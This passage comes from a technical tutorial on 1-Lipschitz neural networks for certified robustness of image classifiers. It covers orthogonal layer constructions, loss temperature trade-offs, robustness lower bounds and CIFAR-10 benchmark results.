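ReLU becomes usable again in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. As Brau and colleagues report, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any real-valued 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region. The earlier obstacle disappears because a single layer can compute x + 2 · ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The correction alone has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but its sum with x has a constant of 1.

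These results all concern a single output, but a classifier with many classes has one score per class. Anil and colleagues extend their theorem to several outputs when the l-infinity norm measures changes in both the input and the outputs. González-Sanz, De Lara and colleagues (*GAN Estimation of Lipschitz Optimal Transport Maps*, 2022) approximate l2-Lipschitz functions with p outputs by treating each output separately. They state that the whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, but their weight limits guarantee this only for each output. If all p outputs equal the same 1-Lipschitz function, the l2 Lipschitz constant of the whole vector can be √p. A classifier whose outputs are each 1-Lipschitz can still use half its margin as the certified radius, but not the margin divided by √2. Brau and colleagues know of no general approximation theorem for vector outputs.

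### Keeping a weight matrix at norm 1

If the activations preserve the gradient, only the weight matrices can shrink it. A square matrix is orthogonal if all its singular values are 1, and it then preserves the length of every vector. Anil and colleagues show that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 represents a function whose gradient norm is 1 almost everywhere, we can set all the singular values of its weight matrices to 1 without changing the function. Requiring orthogonal weights therefore doesn't rule out any such function. Orthogonal matrices also make the product bound exact for a chain of linear layers, since no direction shrinks or grows.

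The available methods treat the same matrix quite differently. The matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has singular values 1.62 and 0.62. The table's last column gives the true Lipschitz constant of ten identical layers stacked without activations.

| Method | Rows of the resulting matrix | Singular values | Constant of ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), (0, 1) | 1.62, 0.62 | 10.1 |
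| Spectral normalisation | (0.62, 0.62), (0, 0.62) | 1, 0.38 | 0.08 |
| AOL | (0.71, 0.58), (0, 0.58) | 1, 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Björck iteration | (0.89, 0.45), (−0.45, 0.89) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Matrix exponential | (0.54, 0.84), (−0.84, 0.54) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Cayley transform | (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) | 1, 1 | 1 |

**Spectral normalisation**, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for GANs, divides W by its spectral norm. It estimates the norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector alternately by W and its transpose until the vector settles in the direction that W stretches most. Power iteration takes little compute, but its estimate is exact only in the limit. Dividing by the norm also shrinks the smaller singular values along with the largest. All of them can still equal 1, but Anil and colleagues found that training rarely produces this result. In their W1 estimates for handwritten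 digits, where a higher value is closer to the truth, networks that sorted in groups of nine reached 1.70 with spectral normalisation and 2.31 with Björck iteration.

**Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL)**, by Prach and Lampert (2022), avoid the iteration. The method computes WᵀW, sums the absolute values in each row i to get D_i, and divides column i of W by √D_i. In the example, WᵀW has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the columns of W are divided by √2 and √3. To see why the result is 1-Lipschitz, let D be the diagonal matrix with entries D_i. Each diagonal entry of D − WᵀW equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Because the matrix is also symmetric, xᵀ(D − WᵀW)x ≥ 0 for every x, so ‖Wx‖² ≤ xᵀDx. Rescaling the columns of W turns the right-hand side into ‖x‖². The bound of 1 therefore holds exactly, even though the rescaled columns are only approximately orthogonal.

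**Björck iteration** approaches the orthogonal matrix nearest to W. In its simplest form, it repeats the step

W ← W · (I + ½ (I − WᵀW)),

where I is the identity matrix. The step turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from the spectrally normalised matrix, the smaller singular value goes from 0.38 to 0.55, 0.74, 0.91, 0.99 and 0.9997. Values between 0 and 1 never rise above 1, so if the matrix starts with norm at most 1, stopping early gives a layer that is flatter than necessary but still 1-Lipschitz. Anil and colleagues ran two or three steps each time the network processed a batch, and 15 or more at the end of training. A step on a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns took them about 0.02 seconds. After training, the program can store the final matrix, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

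**Parseval networks**, by Cisse and colleagues (2017), came earlier and only push the weights towards orthogonality. They add a penalty proportional to the squared size of WᵀW − I. Each gradient step on this penalty changes a singular value s to s + β · s(1 − s²), which is a Björck step when β = 0.5. With the common choice of β = 0.0003, raising a singular value from 0.38 to 0.99 would take about 9,400 steps, even if the classification loss did not disturb the matrix. The penalty takes little compute but does not guarantee a particular Lipschitz constant, so a certificate would still need a separate bound on each matrix.

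**The matrix exponential and the Cayley transform** start from the matrix S = W − Wᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −S. The exponential

exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …

is orthogonal, because its transpose is exp(−S), which undoes it. In the example it is a rotation by one radian. A program has to cut off the series, and then the result is no longer quite orthogonal. Stopping after S²/2 would give singular values of 1.12 instead of 1.

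The Cayley transform (I + S/2)(I − S/2)⁻¹ is exactly orthogonal but requires inverting a matrix. Luo and colleagues note that it can't produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which would reverse some direction. The real exponential can rotate by 180 degrees, but neither method can produce a mirror reflection. Both methods discard part of W, so the resulting matrix may not resemble W. This doesn't harm training, because W is only a set of adjustable numbers from which the layer computes its actual weights.

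**Block reflectors (BRO)**, by Lai and colleagues (2025), do use reflections. For a matrix V with fewer columns than rows, the layer's weights are

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so it is exactly orthogonal. The inverse in the formula has only as many rows as V has columns, so it takes less computation than inverting a full-sized matrix. V must not be square and invertible, because the formula would then always give −I, leaving nothing to learn. If V is the second column of W, (1, 1), the formula gives a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0).

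### Residual layers

Two other constructions limit the linear part and the activation together. The convex potential layer (CPL), by Meunier and colleagues (2022), computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Its derivative is I − 2M, where M is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 because the layer divides by ‖W‖². The eigenvalues of the derivative therefore lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. The one-dimensional layer that produced |x| is a CPL with W = −1 and b = 0.

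How much the layer flattens depends on which ReLU units are positive. For the W in the table, the smaller singular value of the derivative is 1 if neither unit is positive, 0.71 if both are, and 0.53 or 0.24 if only one is. The larger is 1 in all four cases. Computing ‖W‖ again requires power iteration. In their SLL layers, Araujo and colleagues (2023) replaced the norm with row sums like those of AOL, which need no iteration.

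In trained networks, the loss may be much smaller than in the examples. According to Hu and colleagues, experiments show that AOL, CPL and SLL layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training, although their formulas do not require it.

### Why convolutions are harder

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and apply the same weights at every position. We can write such a layer as an ordinary matrix, but with 32 by 32 positions and 64 values per position, called channels, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or over four billion entries. A 3 by 3 kernel for this layer has only 36,864 weights.

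Normalising the kernel instead gives the wrong result. Suppose a layer replaces each pixel in a ring by 0.6 times its value plus 0.8 times the next pixel's value. The kernel (0.6, 0.8) has norm 1, but the layer multiplies a uniform ring by 1.4. If the pixels alternate between 1 and −1, the layer shrinks them to 0.2 times their size.

The uniform and alternating rings have the lowest and highest frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. If the image wraps round at its edges (circular padding), a convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying its waves by a small complex matrix with one row and one column per channel. With suitable scaling, the transform preserves lengths, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these matrices has spectral norm at most 1. A designer can therefore apply any of the methods for ordinary matrices at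 every frequency. Trockman and Kolter did so with the Cayley transform in 2021, and the BRO layers work the same way.

For a 32 by 32 image, this replaces one 65,536-row matrix with 1,024 matrices of 64 rows each. But the corrected kernel generally covers the whole image instead of 3 by 3 pixels, so sliding it over the image would be far too slow. The program has to multiply in the frequency domain instead, so each layer needs a Fourier transform and an inverse transform, even after training. The complex numbers also rule out some of the low-precision arithmetic that makes current hardware fast.

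Other methods keep the kernel small. AOL extends its row sums to kernels. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* introduced BCOP, which builds a kernel of width k from 2k − 1 small matrices that Björck iteration has made orthogonal. After training, AOL and BCOP layers run as standard convolutions with no extra computation. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC), by Singla and Feizi (2021), apply the exponential series to a convolution. Each term of the series is another convolution of the input, so computation grows with the number of terms, even after training.

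Boissin and colleagues extended BCOP in 2025 with adaptive orthogonal convolutions. Earlier orthogonal layers had little support for common variants of convolution, such as skipping positions to produce a smaller image or processing groups of channels separately. The new method supports these variants and keeps the layer orthogonal.

### LipNeXt

All these methods except the Parseval penalty compute the layer's weights from other parameters and must repeat this computation throughout training. Hu and colleagues removed this step in LipNeXt, whose weight matrices start out orthogonal and stay so. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it. LipNeXt first removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface, then multiplies the weight matrix W by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix that represents the step. Because exp(Δ) is orthogonal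 and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, the new W is also on the surface.

Calculating the exponential exactly would take a lot of computation, but training steps in large networks are small, so a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt stops after Δ²/2 if the size of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. It adds the third-power term for sizes up to 0.25 and also the fourth-power term for sizes up to 1. At a size of 0.05, stopping after Δ²/2 raises a singular value by at most about 0.0000002. These errors could become noticeable over thousands of steps, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data. Leaving out this correction lowered CRA on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

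Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent technique for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt replaces them with an operation based on a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately. With circular padding, such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A length-preserving convolution of this kind can therefore only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

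The printed proof assumes equality where it has shown only an inequality, but a shorter argument works. If the layer preserves all lengths, its output for a single bright pixel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of that output. If the first and last non-zero weights of a one-dimensional kernel, a and b, were at different positions, some shift would make only those two overlap. Their product would then have to be zero, which is impossible, so the kernel has only one non-zero weight. For images, the same argument works with the weights in reading order. The theorem omits a necessary condition, that the kernel is small compared with the image. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the weights (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserve all lengths.

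LipNeXt therefore moves information between positions by shifting. For an image X with C channels, one block of the network computes

A(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here p is a learned pattern that marks each position, and R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. S shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. The activation A takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. R makes different blocks shift different mixtures of channels. At the end, the network takes the l2 norm of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

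Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about original positions.

Almost all the parameters are in R and M. With 1,024 channels and 32 blocks, these matrices hold about 67 million weights, and Hu and colleagues scaled the design up to two billion parameters. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million. LipNeXt also trains in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an earlier network that relied on power iteration sometimes overflowed. These savings make the certificate's validity depend on rounding errors throughout training, not only in the final calculation.

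### Comparing the layers

Prach, Brau and colleagues compared the layers available in 2024 on memory, speed and CRA. They favoured CPL overall, but suggested SOC where time and computing power are plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where the finished network has to be fast. The comparison predates BRO, adaptive orthogonal convolutions and LipNeXt. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the methods in their 2026 tutorial because the best choice depends on the hardware, the architecture and the radius to certify.

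Later results suggest that the choice of construction affects robustness less than it affects the compute required. Hu and colleagues list seven earlier methods, including Cayley, SOC, SLL and BRO, all trained on CIFAR-10 with additional generated images and using 59 to 83 million parameters. All seven have a certified robust accuracy (CRA) between 76.4% and 78.3% at the smallest standard radius.

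## Whether the 1-Lipschitz constraint costs accuracy

A 1-Lipschitz score can produce any decision boundary, so the constraint does not in itself lower accuracy. In practice, 1-Lipschitz networks tend to make more errors than ordinary ones, as the hKR network did on ImageNet. One reason is that two nearby inputs with different labels cannot both have large margins, and the training loss determines which gets the larger one. On some data, any classifier must also trade accuracy against robustness, and fitting noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant may take a very large network.

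### Any boundary has a 1-Lipschitz score

In 2018, Huster and colleagues argued that defences based on the Lipschitz constant are limited in what they can represent. Béthune and colleagues disagree. They point out that if an ordinary network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions, because dividing all scores by the same positive number does not change which is highest. So g/L is as accurate as g and exactly as hard to attack.

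The signed distance function supports the same conclusion, because it is 1-Lipschitz for every decision boundary. The constraint therefore limits the slope of the score but not the shape of the boundary. To illustrate this, Béthune and colleagues trained a small 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a curve with ever smaller corners. The mean absolute error fell below 1 on a grid of 400 by 400 pixels.

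For several classes, they set the score of the predicted class to the distance from the boundary and all other scores to zero. This score vector is 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, so the usual certificate, which divides the margin by √2, understates the distance by a factor of √2. But the difference between any two scores is also 1-Lipschitz, so a certificate that uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes is exact.

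A network can only approximate such functions, but this is enough for perfect accuracy if the classes are separated. Suppose inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. Then some 1-Lipschitz score has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least r at every input. A GroupSort network that approximates this score with an error below r classifies every input correctly.

### What the argument leaves open

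Training may not find an accurate 1-Lipschitz network even when one exists. Béthune and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with random ones, and trained a 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. With the hKR loss, the network reproduced the random labels of 99.8% of the training images and certified 91% of them at a radius of 36/255. On new images its accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing. So a 1-Lipschitz network can fit almost any labels, and even large certified radii on the training data do not guarantee accuracy on new images.

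The rescaling argument also applies only to accuracy, because a loose bound on L still makes an ordinary network's certified radii tiny. Even an exact certificate would not always help, since a correctly classified input that lies 0.01 from the boundary has a radius of at most 0.01 under any valid certificate. Such an input counts towards accuracy but not towards CRA at 36/255.

### How temperature distributes the margin

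For a 1-Lipschitz score, the signed radii of two inputs with different labels add up to at most the distance between the inputs. Enlarging one radius can therefore shrink the other, and the loss determines the balance. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss. With two classes and a temperature τ, it is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))),

and most software sets τ to 1. Take two images with different labels that are 0.3 apart. If the score treats them equally, the best it can do is 0.15 for one and −0.15 for the other. At τ = 1 each then has a loss of 0.62, hardly below the 0.69 of a score of zero. At τ = 100 the loss is only 0.0000003. At the default temperature, then, training gains little from separating such a pair and more from enlarging the scores of inputs that are far from the other class.

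Since τ multiplies f, raising the temperature has the same effect on the loss as allowing the network a Lipschitz constant of τ. In an ordinary network, training can raise the constant without any change in τ. Béthune and colleagues prove that the constant grows without limit if training drives the cross-entropy to zero, because the scores of two inputs with different labels keep moving apart while the inputs stay fixed. In one ordinary network trained on handwritten digits, the largest spectral norm grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

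The four-point example, in which 1 and 10 are positive and 0 and 2 are negative, shows the effect of temperature. For each of three temperatures, the table gives the 1-Lipschitz score with the lowest mean cross-entropy.

| τ | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Score at 2 | Score at 10 | Accuracy | CRA at radius 2 | CRA at radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5.04 | −4.04 | −3.04 | 4.96 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
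| 1 | −2.40 | −1.40 | −2.40 | 5.60 | 95% | 95% | 45% |
| 10 | −0.62 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 7.38 | 100% | 45% | 45% |

At τ = 0.1, the best score is x − 5.04, a potential of the KR dual. This is because the loss for small τ is approximately log 2 − τ · y · f(x)/2, so minimising its mean maximises the mean signed radius. At τ = 1, the best score is no longer a potential, but it still misclassifies the rare input at 1, which allows larger radii at 0 and 2. It classifies all four points correctly only when τ is above about 2.9, and the gaps of 1 between neighbours then limit their radii.

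### The trade-off on photographs

Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures. The table gives percentages of test images. The attack is PGD with perturbations of l2 norm at most 36/255.

| τ | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 39.5 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
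| 0.5 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 53.5 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 52.5 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The best temperature τ is 2 for the smallest radius, 1 for the middle one and 0.5 for the largest. Increasing τ from 1 to 8 raises accuracy by about 12 percentage points but lowers CRA at 72/255 by 26 points. It also widens the gap between accuracy under attack and CRA at 36/255 from 5 points to 22, so looser certificates account for part of the lost CRA.

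The accuracies are low partly because the researchers did not augment the training set. In another experiment with randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images, a 1-Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2%. Béthune and colleagues therefore attribute some of the poor accuracy reported for such networks to the default temperature. They varied the parameters of cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the hKR loss, and for all three found a frontier along which higher accuracy meant lower CRA. They recommend comparing methods by these frontiers, since a single trained network gives only one point on a frontier.

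The final temperature τ seems to matter more than the temperatures used earlier in training. On FashionMNIST, the researchers changed τ halfway through training, and two networks that started at different temperatures ended with the same trade-off. Both were only 77% accurate, yet they made the same prediction on 93% of the validation images.

### More data and overfitting

The best temperature for accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the most accurate network had τ = 2 with 1,000 training images, 4 with 5,000 and 8 with all 50,000, though neighbouring temperatures were often nearly as good. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 images raised accuracy from 37.8% to 62.8% at τ = 8, but only from 33.8% to 40.6% at τ = 0.25. According to Béthune and colleagues, a network trained at a low temperature needs fewer images to close the gap between training and validation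 accuracy, but its accuracy then levels off.

They also prove that, for 1-Lipschitz functions on a bounded set of inputs, the lowest achievable training loss converges to the lowest achievable expected loss as the training set grows. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. They then bound the number of training examples needed when predictions count only if the score is at least m in absolute value. Since this bound does not depend on the size of the network, they conclude that a 1-Lipschitz network can be any size without overfitting, if m is suitable.

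This guarantee is vacuous for images. The bound depends on how many inputs 1-Lipschitz functions can label in every possible way with scores of at least m, and any set of inputs at least 2m apart can be labelled this way. With m = 36/255, the space of CIFAR-sized images has room for more than 10^5,000 such inputs, so 50,000 training images are far too few to give a useful bound. The random-label experiment shows that overfitting with large margins does happen.

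### Losses that aim at a radius

Several losses have a parameter for the radius that the designer wants to certify. The simplest is the hinge term of the hKR loss used alone, max(0, m − y · f(x)), where m is that radius. Its gradient with respect to f(x) has the same magnitude for every input whose signed radius is below m.

Lipschitz-margin training applies cross-entropy to scores in which every wrong class has been given a head start. For an input with true class t and a target radius c, the loss is

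−log( exp(f_t) / (exp(f_t) + Σ_{i≠t} exp(f_i + √2 · c · L)) ).

The true class keeps the highest score after this change only if the certified radius exceeds c, so most of the loss comes from inputs whose certified radius is below or near c.

GloRo, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds an extra class that stands for abstaining. If y is the predicted class and L_yi is the Lipschitz constant of f_y − f_i, the score of the extra class is

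the maximum over i ≠ y of f_i + ε · L_yi.

This exceeds f_y exactly when the certified radius is below ε. The extra score depends only on the rival closest to overtaking the predicted class, so the penalty favours inputs with one close rival. EMMA, a later loss by Hu and colleagues, instead adjusts the scores of all wrong classes before computing the cross-entropy, by amounts that change during training, according to *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In the formula for Lipschitz-margin training, each wrong class would then have its own changing amount in place of √2 · c · L.

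Fazlyab and colleagues put the radius itself into the loss. For correctly classified inputs, they add a penalty λ · g(R), where g is a decreasing function and

R = −(1/t) · log Σ_{i≠y} exp(−t · (f_y − f_i)/L_yi).

Here t is a positive constant that controls the smoothing. R is a smooth version of the multi-class certified radius and never exceeds it. For the earlier example with radii of 1.4 and 1.2 against two rivals, t = 10 gives R = 1.187. The penalty gives more weight to inputs that are classified correctly but lie close to the boundary. The rest of the loss handles misclassified inputs.

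Singla and colleagues proposed certificate regularisation in 2022, which subtracts γ · max(0, M) from the cross-entropy, where M is the true class's score minus the highest other score. Every correctly classified input gets the same reward per unit of margin, however large its margin already is. Lai and colleagues object that this spends the network's limited capacity on inputs that do not need it. Their logit-annealing loss is

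−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the predicted probability of the true class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by T. The offset sets a target margin, T acts as the inverse of τ, and the factor (1 − p)^β reduces the weight of inputs that already exceed the target.

The table shows how fast each loss falls as an input's signed radius grows, for a two-class score with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Losses with a target radius use 0.2, and the other settings are τ = 10, T = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and β = 2. Dividing the cross-entropy terms by τ makes the rows comparable.

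| Loss | Signed radius −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Certificate regularisation | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Logit annealing | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

In tests by Lai and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii were most unequal with certificate regularisation. On ImageNet, switching an existing network to logit annealing raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points and certified robust accuracy (CRA) at 108/255 by 1.8 points. On CIFAR-10, the smaller of their two networks gained 0.7 points of accuracy but lost 2.0 points of CRA at 108/255, so there the new loss mostly traded certified robustness for accuracy.

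Their theoretical case for limited capacity is weak. It starts from a valid lower bound on the training loss, which is high if the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well it can fit random labels, is low. They then give an upper bound on this complexity of L/s times the average input norm, where s is the margin at which their loss reaches zero. For images with a norm of 10, L = 1 and s = 0.2, this upper bound is 50, but the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1, so the bound does not show that the complexity is low. A simpler argument that margins cannot grow indefinitely uses the distances between inputs with different labels.

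### Whether the data force a trade-off

A classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Béthune and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the classes in most image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, are separable. In the random-label experiment, 91% of the CIFAR-100 training images had a certified radius of at least 36/255. Two images with different labels and certified radii of r must be at least 2r apart, so any two of these images with different random labels are at least 0.28 apart. The distances between training images therefore allow nearly perfect CRA on those images at the smallest standard radius.

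Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive an exact limit on accuracy under attack for two equally frequent classes. Suppose an attacker can move each input by up to ε. If a positive and a negative input are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives this point a single label, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

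To find the unavoidable errors, let a transport plan pay 1 for each unit of mass that it moves farther than 2ε and nothing for the rest, and let C be the lowest possible total. The cheapest plan pairs up a share 1 − C of the mass at distances of at most 2ε. Each of these pairs causes at least one error in two inputs, so the error rate under attack is at least (1 − C)/2. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier attains this value:

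lowest possible error rate under attack = (1 − C)/2.

Pydi and Jog studied the same transport problem.

In the four-point example, C is 1 for ε below 0.5, so a classifier can avoid all errors. From ε = 0.5, the mass at 1 no longer contributes to C, which falls to 0.9, so the lowest possible error rate is 5%. That rate rises to 30% at ε = 4 and 50% at ε = 5. The potential in the temperature table achieves the lowest possible error rate at ε = 3, with a CRA of 95%, but at ε = 0.4 it misclassifies the point 1, although a classifier without errors exists.

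Unlike the cost in W1, this cost does not depend on how far mass moves once the distance exceeds 2ε. Like the total variation distance, C stays the same if the mass at 10 moves out to 1,000, provided that ε is below 4. The cost is also not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. With 2ε = 1, moving mass from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2 has cost 0, but moving it from 0 to 2 has cost 1. The dual therefore does not reduce to a single 1-Lipschitz function. W1 still gives a weaker bound on the error rate. The cost is never more than the distance divided by 2ε, so C ≤ W1/(2ε), and the error rate is at least (1 − W1/(2ε))/2. In the example, this bound is positive only for ε above 4.05.

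The theorem's limit applies to any classifier, and 1-Lipschitz scores can reach it. The signed distance to the best classifier's decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function, and its absolute value is at least ε wherever the classifier's prediction withstands every perturbation up to ε. It therefore certifies the same inputs, except against perturbations of length exactly ε. If a trained 1-Lipschitz network falls short of the limit, the cause is the architecture, the training or a lack of data, not the Lipschitz constraint alone.

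Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images per class and the l2 norm. Ordinary networks trained on attacked images had a higher error rate under attack than the limit, and the gap grew with ε. Training no longer converged beyond an ε of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on FashionMNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Even 1.5 is more than three times the largest standard certified radius. But these limits apply to the sampled images, and the full classes may be harder to separate. As with W1, sampling raises the transport cost on average, which makes the lowest possible error rate look too small.

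*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends this line of work with bounds that depend on the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

A trade-off can also arise because the attacker's norm does not match the shape of the data. Bhagoji and colleagues analyse two classes whose inputs are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and independent noise of variance 1 in each feature. Suppose μ is 1 in one feature and 0.1 in 300 others, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.1 (an l-infinity attack). The attacker can then erase the difference between the classes in all 300 weak features, so the best classifier under attack uses only the strong one. The table compares this classifier with the best one without an attack.

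| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all features | 2.3% | 32.6% |
| Uses the strong feature only | 15.9% | 18.4% |

No classifier does better than 2.3% in the first column or 18.4% in the second, and none achieves both. If the attacker is limited in the l2 norm instead, the classifier that uses all the features is best at every ε. Its score is linear and can be rescaled to be 1-Lipschitz, so a 1-Lipschitz constraint in the l2 norm does not reduce accuracy on these data.

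### The law of robustness

Even when the classes are well separated, a network may be too small to fit them with a low Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke addressed this problem in 2021 by proving the law of robustness. According to *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025), a network that fits its training data must have a large l2 Lipschitz constant unless it has many more parameters than training points. The law also covers many models that are not neural networks.

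A simplified case shows where the requirement comes from. Suppose n inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, their labels are coin flips, and the network has to output exactly 1 or −1 at each input. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on such a sphere. The share of inputs at which it exceeds its mean by 1 or more is at most about exp(−d/(2L²)), and the same bound holds for falling below the mean by 1 or more. If the mean is zero or less, the function has to exceed it by at least 1 at every input labelled 1, which is about half of them. If the mean is positive, the function has to fall below it by at least 1 at every input labelled −1. The probability that a given function fits all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/(4L²)).

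A network with p parameters of b bits each can represent at most 2^(bp) functions. For one of them to fit the labels, bp has to be at least of the order of nd/L². So for a fixed number of bits, L has to be at least of the order of

√(nd/p).

The certified radius of each input is 1/L, which is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)). With d = 3,072 dimensions and p/n = 10 parameters per training input, this is about 0.06. Most pairs of inputs on a unit sphere in that many dimensions are about 1.4 apart, so the distances alone would allow radii of about 0.7. Radii of that order require p to be comparable to nd, which is about 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the number of parameters needed in practice may be much smaller.

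The simplified argument assumes random labels, inputs on which every Lipschitz function is nearly constant, and a limited number of possible networks. Dirksen and colleagues say the law requires an exact fit and suggest that an approximate fit might avoid it. In the simplified case, a looser fit that accepts outputs of 0.5 and −0.5 only halves the lower bound on L. Dirksen and colleagues also note that the law covers only the l2 norm and leaves other l-p norms open.

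A classifier can be accurate on new data without fitting noisy labels. Training at a low temperature can leave mislabelled images on the wrong side of the boundary, but it may do the same to rare, correctly labelled images, like the input at 1 in the four-point example.

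## What 1-Lipschitz networks certify in practice

LipNeXt, which has the best published results for a 1-Lipschitz network, certifies about 73% of CIFAR-10 test images at an l2 radius of 36/255 when trained only on the standard training set, and about 82% when also trained on artificially generated images. On ImageNet, it certifies about 41% at that radius and 22% at a radius of 1. These figures come from its designers' own tests. Randomized smoothing can certify more, but it requires running the network many times per image. Adversarially trained networks resist larger perturbations in tests, but the training does not guarantee robustness.

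### CIFAR-10 with the standard training set

The networks in the table were trained only on the 50,000 standard CIFAR-10 training images. LiResNet is a residual network whose training penalises an estimate of its Lipschitz constant. Accuracy and CRA are percentages of test images.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
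| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 2021 | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| CPL | 2022 | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRO | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
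| LipNeXt, smaller | 2026 | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

In five years, CRA at the smallest radius rose by about 12 percentage points and clean accuracy by about 10. CRA has improved less at 108/255, where AOL's 49.0% from 2022 is still the highest figure and SLL's 47.1% also exceeds both LipNeXt results. AOL reaches this with lower clean accuracy. At that radius, it certifies 68% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 51% for the larger LipNeXt.

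The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so each percentage has a sampling error of up to about one point, and smaller differences between networks mean little.

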